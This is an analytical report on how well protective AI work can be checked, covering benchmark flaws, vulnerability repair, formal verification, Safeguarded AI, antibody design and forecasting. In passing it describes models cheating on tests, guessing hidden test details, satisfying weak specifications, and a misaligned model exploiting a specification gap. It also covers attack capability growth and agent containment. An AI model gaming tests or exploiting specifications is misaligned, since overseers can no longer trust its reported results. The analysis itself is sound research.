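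OpenAI had already tried to remove the faulty problems. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the 500, which found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. For one problem, the developers had fixed three faults at once, but the description mentioned only one.

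The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. If all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems would be faulty. Tests that reject correct work make a problem look hard, so they would show up in this sample. The audit would tend to miss tests that accept bad work, because they make a problem look easy and OpenAI did not audit the easy ones.

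A faulty test can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its reasoning for one of them, it used details of a later release of the software to work out the name of a parameter that the hidden tests required. If a developer trained a model on such problems, the score would favour remembering or guessing what the original programmers wrote over skill at repair.

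OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. It estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents with a final human judgement marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), and a panel of software engineers marked 249 (34.1%). An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable as written, a narrower category than broken.

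The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be due to tests that miss incomplete work, which was the main fault in 9.4% of tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

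When a test rejects correct work, the model learns less from a good attempt or learns to imitate irrelevant details. Training makes bad work more likely when a test accepts it. This second error is worse for a protective task, because people will believe that a vulnerability is gone when it isn't. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) criticises SWE-bench-style benchmarks for this, since a patch can pass every existing test and keep the vulnerable behaviour. Some models also learn to cheat on tests deliberately, which is a separate problem from honest mistakes that the tests miss.

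### From an accepted patch to safer software

Even a correct patch protects nobody until the program's maintainers accept it and its users install it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) took three AI tools' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, ran all of the developers' other tests on them, and found that 7.2–8.4% were wrong. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI abilities, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions.

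METR warns against treating this as a fixed limit on what models can do, because the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. The patches also came from models from 2024 and 2025. Still, a maintainer's decision depends on more than whether the program runs correctly, since the maintainer will have to maintain the code for years. A designer could add that decision to the score, but maintainers' time is already scarce.

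In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses the model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic now thinks progress is limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them.

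Anthropic's public figures on open-source software support the same conclusion. As of the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to figures quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to a press report reposted on longform.social.

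The low share partly reflects timing. Zhang and colleagues describe 90 days as the standard period for keeping a reported flaw confidential while maintainers work on it, and Glasswing was less than two months old. But the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that outsiders have to take the data on trust.

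After its final, DARPA offered the finalists a further $1.4 million in prizes for finding and fixing flaws in critically important software, and tracked how they worked with the maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects. These prizes reward something much closer to V, but they take months and need people to judge the results, so they could not replace an automatic score in training.

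The score also doesn't measure how much each flaw matters. In the AI Cyber Challenge, points depended on the type of submission, its speed and its accuracy. Five of the 63 planted flaws were the same error repeated within one large function, and each counted separately. One flaw in a program that runs hospital equipment may deserve more attention than all five, but training a model to repair as many flaws as possible doesn't reward it for repairing the most dangerous ones first. Severity ratings help, but someone still has to judge who uses the program, whether an attacker could reach the flaw and what would happen then.

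### Training defence also trains attack

The checker needs an input that triggers the flaw, and a system that must find such inputs itself is practising an attacker's skill. A discovered flaw is also easier to check than a repair, because one working trigger proves the flaw exists. Verifier's law would therefore predict faster progress at finding flaws than at repairing them. The backlog in Project Glasswing fits that prediction, although much of the delay comes from the maintainers' workload rather than from the models' ability to write patches.

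Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt the competition's systems for attack. They argue that the benefits outweigh this risk because the systems repair flaws as well as find them, which lets defenders act before attackers do. The argument is strongest where a patch quickly reaches users. If finding a flaw takes hours and installing the repair takes months, wider access to the same model could help attackers more in the meantime.

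A developer could reduce the danger by training only the repair half, using known flaws and ready-made triggers, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the two agents. But a fixed trigger is the weak check that let so many bad patches through, and *P2Patch* got better results by searching for ways past each patch. Making the repair score more accurate therefore tends to require more of the ability that developers wanted to leave out. The search could run in a separate, more tightly controlled system, so that the released model is trained only on that system's verdicts, but someone would still have to build and guard the system.

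AI models have quickly become better at attacking software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It uses these results to calculate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

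The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the tests could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. AISI also limited how much text the models could process, which made results comparable over time but understated what the newest models could do. Its larger tests used small, undefended networks, and AISI cautions that the results do not show how models would perform against defended ones.

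As with FrontierMath, the fast progress fits verifier's law but doesn't show that checkability caused it. To test whether it did, researchers would need equally careful measurements of progress on work that is hard to check, such as deciding which of a thousand flaws to repair first. AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's measurements of software tasks in general, but those tasks are also mostly checkable.

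## Verified software and verified AI actions: proofs as the checker

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs that someone thought to include. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every possible input. Many protective tasks end in a claim that something cannot happen, such as "no photo can crash this viewer". A proof can establish such a claim, and a computer can check the proof quickly.

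### From specification to checked proof

1. Someone writes a specification in formal logic. Its preconditions state what the program may assume about the input, and its postconditions state what must be true of the output.
2. Someone writes the program.
3. Someone writes a proof that the output meets the postconditions for every input that meets the preconditions.
4. A proof checker goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

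A person or an AI model can do the first three steps. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any proof step that doesn't follow. In Lean, the author supplies the proof steps, often with help from automated tools. In Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs), the author adds hints to the program and an automatic solver searches for the rest of the proof.

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and writes a single postcondition: no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. The proof takes one line, and the checker is right to accept it. The table shows what happens to the list [3, 1, 3] as the author adds clauses to the postcondition.

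| Postcondition | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ] |
| It is in order and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| It is in order and contains each number exactly as often as the input does | None: only [1, 3, 3] passes |

Proving that a program meets the last specification takes work. Insertion sort, for example, takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in a growing list. The author has to prove that one insertion keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of the new number. The result for lists of any length then follows by induction. A bug that drops repeated numbers would block this proof, although a program with that bug would meet the first specification. The last specification still doesn't limit running time, so a program that takes a century to sort a thousand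 numbers would meet it.

If the score R is 1 whenever the checker accepts the proof, R can differ from the real value V because the specification leaves out something people wanted, or because the real computer and the surrounding software don't behave as the proof assumes. Replacing tests with proofs removes the errors that come from untested inputs, but makes the result depend heavily on the specification.

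### How well models write verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes a program from a description in ordinary language. For most tasks, the models had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

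| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

The models usually wrote the program without trouble but struggled with the proof. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean came last because the models had been trained to use it mostly for mathematics, and because people who write Lean proofs get constant feedback while the models got it only five times. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the program already exists and the model only has to complete its proof, the best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

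Results in Lean have since improved greatly. On VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, the best result its creators reported in 2025 was 4.9% of the proofs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that resolved all 189, meaning that it proved either the required statement or its negation for each task. The system, developed mainly at Amazon Web Services, runs Anthropic's Fable 5 model without extra training. An agent can hand parts of a proof to other agents, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. The system also resolved 597 of the 600 statements in NTP4VC, a benchmark drawn from existing verification projects, on which earlier general-purpose models had proved fewer than 2%.

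Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test. AI agents wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, existing tools translated these programs into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about what the programs do. Because a computer stores most numbers in a fixed number of bits, adding two large numbers can produce a wrong result or an error, and the proofs have to show that this never happens. With 30 minutes for each statement, the system proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000, or 52.7%. The rate was 67% for easy puzzles and 38% for hard ones. Some of the statements it failed to prove may be false, since an AI agent wrote them and the automatic search for counterexamples catches only some errors.

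Verifying a function inside a large existing program is a different task, because the proof depends on the rest of the program. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system that succeeded on 51.0% of such tasks in Rust. The system also verified 23 previously unverified functions in CortenMM, part of the Asterinas operating system. The three sets of results come from different tasks and models, so they can't show exactly how much harder real software is. They suggest that models have nearly mastered small benchmark problems, while much of ordinary software remains difficult.

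Proof checking also makes a good training reward. Ganguly and colleagues propose using their tasks this way but have not tried it. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), programme director David Dalrymple argued that such a reward is much harder to hack than a test suite, because the model has to prove its program correct in all cases. The known loopholes are few and easy to describe. A model might add a false assumption, from which anything follows, or use a Lean keyword that marks a proof as unfinished but lets the file compile. It might also replace the postcondition with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues scanned for such tricks, and Ganguly and colleagues stopped their agents from changing the statement or adding assumptions. These measures protect the specification from tampering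 by the model, but they can't fix one that was wrong from the start.

### How often specifications miss what people meant

People make many mistakes when writing specifications, even for a benchmark. CLEVER is a set of 161 Lean programming tasks with human-written specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI agents to audit it and judged 80 of the specifications wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings.

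In 48 of the 80 cases, the author had expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "and" instead of "if". For a function that should return the largest number in a list, the author might mean "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number" but write "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number". No program can satisfy the second version when the list is empty. In another 21 cases, the author had misread the task description.

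Someone is likely to notice a specification that demands too much, because it blocks the proof, whereas one that demands too little makes the proof easier. When Sosso and colleagues asked the agents only to write programs and prove them correct, the agents noticed about half of the flawed specifications. In most of the other cases, they proved a program correct against the wrong specification. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, did this 34 times. A weak specification is therefore like a test that accepts bad work, and training would reward a model for satisfying it.

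Models may already write better specifications than these. Without guidance, Claude made errors in 10 of its own specifications for the 161 tasks, and with a short set of guidelines this fell to 2. But Claude also did the judging. Sosso and colleagues inspected its work, and CLEVER's creators reviewed only the findings about their benchmark. In another 13 tasks the description had more than one reasonable reading, usually because it was unclear how the function should treat unusual inputs, and a proof cannot show which reading the user intended.

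*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines what models had proved when they wrote the specifications themselves. The researchers reproduced an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and Dafny's compiler translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs written for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. Dafny had confirmed that those programs would finish running and would not break the language's rules, but not that they gave the right answers. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" percentage rather than the method, which was not designed to prove more.

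Their own system requires every proof to refer to a named specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications are a likely reason, though some failures could have other causes, such as a faulty test. In one example, the specification for a function that finds the largest number in a list requires only that the result not be negative, so a function that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] meets it.

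Bursuc and colleagues found fewer errors when they inspected a small sample of solved tasks by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and models had translated another 15% badly from one language to another. The studies used different tasks and definitions of error, so the percentages can't be averaged. But even the lowest error rate would matter in security software, where an attacker can look for a program whose specification left something out.

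Vempaty and colleagues recommend checking that each specification accepts known right answers and rejects known wrong ones. This catches the function that returns 0, but someone has to think of the wrong answers. Comparing two independently written specifications also helps, although Sosso and colleagues found that CLEVER's method counts any two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either. Training a model to write specifications is also difficult, because an incomplete specification can earn full reward. Ganguly and colleagues suggest asking an agent for a true property of a program and rewarding it if the prover confirms the property. "The output is in order" is true of every correct sorting program, so it would earn the same reward as the complete specification.

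Errors can also lie outside the verified program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most arose where verified code met unverified code, because the proofs relied on false assumptions about the network, the files or the tools. Verification can still give strong protection in practice. In DARPA's HACMS programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

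### From programs to AI behaviour

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes applying the same method to AI systems' actions in the world. The approach has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model, either as a proof or as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

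The world model only has to cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where the facts are uncertain, it should allow for more than can really happen, which is called a conservative overapproximation. For instance, if patients clear a drug from their blood at different speeds, the model includes the whole range, so a guarantee that holds for the model also holds for each patient within that range.

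An example of a drug pump, with invented numbers, shows how the three components fit together. Each hour, the patient's body removes between 10% and 30% of the drug in the blood, and then the pump gives a dose that raises the level by 1 unit. The drug is dangerous above 10 units and has no effect below 3.

- If the level is at most 10, then an hour later it is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, so it never becomes dangerous.
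- If the level is at least 3, then an hour later it is at least 0.7 × 3 + 1 = 3.1, so the drug keeps working.

These two lines are a complete proof for any number of hours, if the level starts between 3 and 10. The specification needs both limits, because a pump that never gives any drug would satisfy a specification with only the upper limit, just as the empty list satisfied the first specification for sorting.

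Now suppose a patient with kidney disease removes only 5% an hour. A level of 10 rises to 10.5 after one hour and eventually approaches 20. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model doesn't cover this patient. A designer can reduce the danger by comparing the measured level with the range the model predicts and switching to a simpler backup if the level falls outside it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a research programme at ARIA, describes this combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and proposes verifying the three together.

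A power grid needs a much larger world model, covering generators, transmission lines, demand and weather. The specification might limit the probability of a blackout relative to the existing controls. If a neural network controls the grid, nobody could write the proof by hand, so Ammann proposes that AI systems search for certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of the system a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the controller's actions always lower the number, the system settles down and can't return to states with higher numbers. Researchers can train a neural network to find such a function, and a separate checker then confirms that the function has the required property everywhere.

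| Component | Drug pump | Power grid | "Do not harm people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How quickly patients clear the drug | Equipment, demand and weather | Everyone the AI could affect and how they might react |
| Safety specification | An upper and a lower drug level | A limit on the probability of a blackout | A definition of harm that covers indirect and delayed effects |
| Verifier | Two lines of arithmetic | A certificate found by AI and checked by a separate program | A limit on harm that holds for every possible reaction |

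The last column is harder in every row. Almost any effect of a general-purpose AI could matter to whether someone comes to harm, so the world model can leave out very little. The specification has to settle questions people disagree about, such as whether the AI may help an adult take a risk, or how to weigh a small harm to many people against a large harm to one. Overapproximation also stops being useful. A model that allows for every way people might react to advice will include some disastrous reactions, so the verifier would have to reject all advice, leaving the system safe but useless, like the pump that never gives any drug.

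### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the difficulty begins well before human harm. He writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Scientists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and he estimates that proposals that rely on modelling it exactly would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

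Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification can itself contain probabilities. This answers the charge that proponents demand certainty, and it fits cases like the pump, where ranges can stand in for exact knowledge. But the calculated probability depends on the world model. If the verifier calculates a one-in-a-million risk of disaster and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the upper limit on the risk is slightly over 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several world models at once, which helps when experts disagree about which is right, but not when all the models leave out the same danger.

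Human psychology is the most difficult case. Defenders present the approach as a way to use AI systems that may no longer be safe to talk to because they could model people's minds and exploit them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. The commenter suspected that the answer was either not to build such systems or to use them only for tasks with formally checkable results, and wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work those tasks make up. That amount matters because a developer who accepts the restriction has to compete with others who don't. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that using AI only to produce verified tools, instead of building generally capable systems, would be uncompetitive.

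Another comment on the same reply called it "risible" to claim that researchers could verify any nontrivial safety property. It added that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system while it runs. The second point seems mistaken, because the guarantee for the pump holds only if the patient clears the drug at a rate within the modelled range, and the monitor checks that condition. But the monitor needs a safe fallback, such as stopping the pump, and enough time to use it. There is no equivalent for a persuasive message, which nobody can withdraw after someone has read it.

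Max Tegmark, who also worked on the vericoding benchmark, suggests a way to avoid verifying neural networks directly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that analyzed a network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program that does the same, and proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. People could then use the program instead of the network. He calls this a toy example. Addition has a complete specification that fits on one line, but for a network that gives medical advice, someone would first have to define what counts as correct.

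The two sides disagree much less about software. One participant in the same discussion thought most of the plan was too immature to matter soon but wanted to keep the part about securing software. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to build verified tools, though he doesn't accept it as a substitute for other safety work. The world model needed to verify a program consists mostly of the rules of its programming language, which people designed and wrote down, and nothing comparable exists for the physical world.

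### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA set out to test the approach in practice with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that runs until the end of 2027. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Its designers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI act only after a verifier approves the action.

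The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025 it cancelled a strand on training specialised AI models, because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon. Ganguly and colleagues used a commercial model without extra training, and their results suggest he was right about writing proofs. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this strand into tools for modelling and verification. It then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity the programme's main application, although the first-round projects continue. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over from Dalrymple as director.

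ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that other people run without it. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. Neither ARIA nor Ammann concedes that the critics were right about the physical world. But the programme has moved towards the area where the critics had the fewest objections, so its results will provide less evidence about whether the full proposal could work.

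Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that control power grids, water systems and air traffic. Such a firewall could protect a power grid without a model of the grid, because the specification only has to define which messages may pass. More recently, ARIA has put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

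Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, most of what people have to trust will be the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to check carefully. CLEVER shows how difficult that is, since its creators got half of their specifications wrong even for short, simple functions. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that would show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Another part studies how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable. Ammann leaves open how much AI can help with this work, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are. A misaligned model couldn't get a false proof past the checker, but it could help write a specification with a gap it could exploit.

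Some of the new projects aim to contain AI agents, a protective task with an unusually clear specification. A developer might require that nothing leave the agent's computer except through one approved channel. A proof of this property could cover everything the agent might try inside the software, and the developer would not have to define harm. The proof would hold only if the hardware behaves as modeled, and it would not cover what happens when a person reads a message that came through the approved channel.

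## Outcomes that are slow, rare or shaped by an opponent

Test suites and proof checkers return results quickly, and a developer can reset the program and try again. For some other protective tasks, success is just as easy to define. A vaccine should prevent infection, a warning should come before the disaster, and a safeguard should block dangerous requests. But nobody can recreate the real conditions at will. The outcome may take years to appear, almost never happen, or depend on people who change their behaviour to get around the system. Developers then train on a substitute outcome that appears sooner or more often, and its usefulness depends on how much of the real value V it preserves.

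### Slow outcomes: antibodies and vaccines

An antibody is a protein that attaches to a particular target, such as part of a virus. Doctors can give antibodies as a drug, while a vaccine causes the body to make its own. AI models can now design antibodies from scratch, using the structure of the target and the place where the antibody should attach. A laboratory then makes the antibody and tests whether it attaches.

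Binding has a clear numerical score, the dissociation constant K_D, the concentration of antibody at which half the target molecules are occupied. At concentration C, the occupied share is C / (C + K_D), so a lower K_D means tighter binding. The tightest-binding antibody that Latent Labs (2025) reported in *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* had a K_D of 0.026 nanomolar. At a concentration of 1 nanomolar, it would occupy about 97% of its target, while another of the company's antibodies, with a K_D of 77 nanomolar, would occupy about 1% of its target.

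Until recently, researchers had to test thousands or millions of designs to find one that bound. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, Chai Discovery (2025) tested at most 20 designs against each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound, and half the targets had at least one binder. Going from design to laboratory results took less than two weeks. Latent Labs tested 4 to 24 designs per target in each antibody format and found binders for 9 of 18 targets. Results still vary widely. *Antibodies from Thin Air*, a comparison of antibody design systems, gives a hit rate of only 4% for Absci's Origin-1 (2026). It also gives 50% for Latent-X2, but that is the share of targets with a binder, whereas Chai Discovery's 16% is the share of designs that bound, so readers can't use these numbers to rank the systems.

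AI agents can also run the design process. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave two Anthropic models a list of targets, a computing budget and written guidance. The models chose where on each target the proteins should attach, installed the design software and, after 24 to 48 hours, delivered 30 ranked computer designs for each target. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured whether they bound. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound (27%), and at least one design bound for 14 of the 15 targets. These were small proteins rather than antibodies, so the rate isn't directly comparable with the others. Even this fast check sometimes fails. A sixteenth target clumped together during the tests, so none of its 120 designs gave a usable result.

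Binding is only an early link in the chain that leads to protection.

| Stage | What it measures | Rough time | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction | Whether a computer model expects the design to bind | Minutes | The real protein doesn't bind |
| Binding test | Whether the protein attaches to its target | Two weeks, including design | It is hard to manufacture or store |
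| Tests of drug properties | Whether it clumps, survives heat or sticks to other proteins | Weeks | The immune system attacks it |
| Tests on donated blood cells | Whether human immune cells react to it | Days | A whole body reacts differently |
| Animal studies | Safety and effect in a living body | Months | People differ from animals |
| Trials in people | Protection and side effects | Years | Rare side effects appear later, or the virus changes |

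Latent Labs tested its antibodies further along this chain than earlier work on AI-designed antibodies had. Of its binders, 47% met all four of its thresholds for drug properties. Four antibodies against one target caused no detectable reaction in immune cells from ten healthy donors. The company writes that drug candidates often fail for reasons other than weak binding, and that improving one property can make another worse. Training a model on binding alone would not penalize it for making other properties worse. Developers can add the other laboratory measures to the score, which would bring R closer to V, but none of these antibodies had yet been through animal studies or trials.

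Those last stages are too slow for training. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, Absci allowed 24 months for its first antibody designed from scratch to reach the application to begin human trials. The trials usually take several more years.

A vaccine trial can take a lot of work and produce little feedback. Suppose one unvaccinated person in a hundred catches a disease within six months. Researchers give the vaccine to 10,000 people and a placebo to another 10,000. Six months later, they count 10 infections in the vaccine group and 100 in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevented 90% of infections. This result is close to V, but it scores only one design. Comparing eight designs, as the earlier example did with a model's eight attempts at a program, would take 90,000 volunteers even with a shared placebo group. If the disease has not yet begun to spread, which is the case that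 matters most for preventing a pandemic, neither group has any infections and the trial produces no score.

A faster way to estimate whether a vaccine protects people is to measure the antibodies in volunteers' blood a few weeks after the injection. This avoids a wait of years and works even when nobody is catching the disease. But antibody levels don't measure protection directly, so researchers must establish the link between the two separately for each disease. Antibody tests also miss slow or uncommon side effects.

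Simulation is faster still, because structure predictors let a designer discard most candidates before making any. In one set of Latent Labs' benchmarks, only about 1% of generated antibodies passed this filter. Shanehsazzadeh measured how well such predictors pick out real binders, using 3,532 older designs of which 391 bound. On a scale where 1 means that every binder ranks above every non-binder, the best combination of predictors scored 0.66, while a random ordering would score roughly 0.11. The simulator therefore recovers much of the information about binding, and each attempt costs almost nothing. But it provides almost no information about fever, manufacturing or how long protection lasts, and running it more often doesn't add any.

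### Rare outcomes: early warning by forecasting

An early-warning system should give the probability of a dangerous event before it happens. The usual score for such a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an outbreak an 80% chance of spreading scores 0.04 if it spreads and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

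Exaggerating doesn't improve the expected score. If the true probability is q, the expected score of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If the true probability is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, while forecasts of 50% and 90% both have 0.25. This score gives forecasting an exact objective, and the checker needs only the outcome to apply it.

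Companies can train a model to forecast by using questions that have already been resolved. They give the model a snapshot of the information available on a date before the outcome was known, ask it the question and score its answer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) points out that developers can wipe an AI system's memory and repeat this as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person. Lightning Rod trained its Foresight-32B model this way. The model scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions outside its training set, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model without that training.

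However, replay works best on questions resolved after the model's training data ended, because the model can't unlearn an outcome that the data contained. Search results may also reveal what happened later. Usually only months or a year or two have passed since the training data ended, so developers can replay many short-term forecasts but hardly any ten-year ones.

*ForecastBench* (2024), a public test of AI forecasting, avoids leaks by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. At first, models did worse than superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The best, from Cassi AI, was also the first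 AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

The institute's main caveat is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes, human forecasts can't be collected after the fact. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters rarely updated their answers and worked largely alone, whereas teams usually do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, since it sells superforecasters' predictions. The institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026, which will answer part of these objections.

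A more important objection for early warning is that, on market questions, the systems can see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Good Judgment cites the institute's own finding that the predictions of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), writing on a forecasting forum, recalculated the results of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. None had clearly beaten the price after correcting for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters hadn't either, so this doesn't show that people are better. But it does mean that the market results are little evidence of how well these systems would do on a new danger that nobody is betting on.

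AI systems did well in direct competition too. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it. One question was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people beyond the passengers of one ship, which is close to what a biological early-warning system would have to judge. But the Cup's questions cover only about four months, and its human entrants may not be the best in the world. In February, Metaculus (2026) had reported that its selected professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes the tournament results as closer to exhibitions than strict comparisons.

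Officials also need to know what would happen if they acted, such as how much closing schools would shrink an outbreak. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Newer systems have probably improved, but the institute was still preparing the experiment to measure by how much.

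### Why catastrophes provide almost no scores

The Brier score works well for events that happen fairly often, but it barely penalizes a forecaster who ignores rare ones. If a disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always answers 0 has an expected score worse by only 0.000001 than one who gives the right probability. Even after a thousand such questions, there is a 37% chance that no disaster has happened and the forecaster who answered 0 has a perfect score. The logarithmic loss used to train language models would penalize that answer infinitely, but only after a disaster had happened.

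Successful warnings make a forecaster's record harder to interpret. If a forecaster gives an outbreak a 60% chance of spreading and officials contain it because of the warning, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.36. Lower scores are better, so someone who gave it 10% and contributed nothing to the containment does better, with 0.01. Forecasters could instead predict what would happen if officials did nothing, but once officials act, nobody can check whether the prediction was right.

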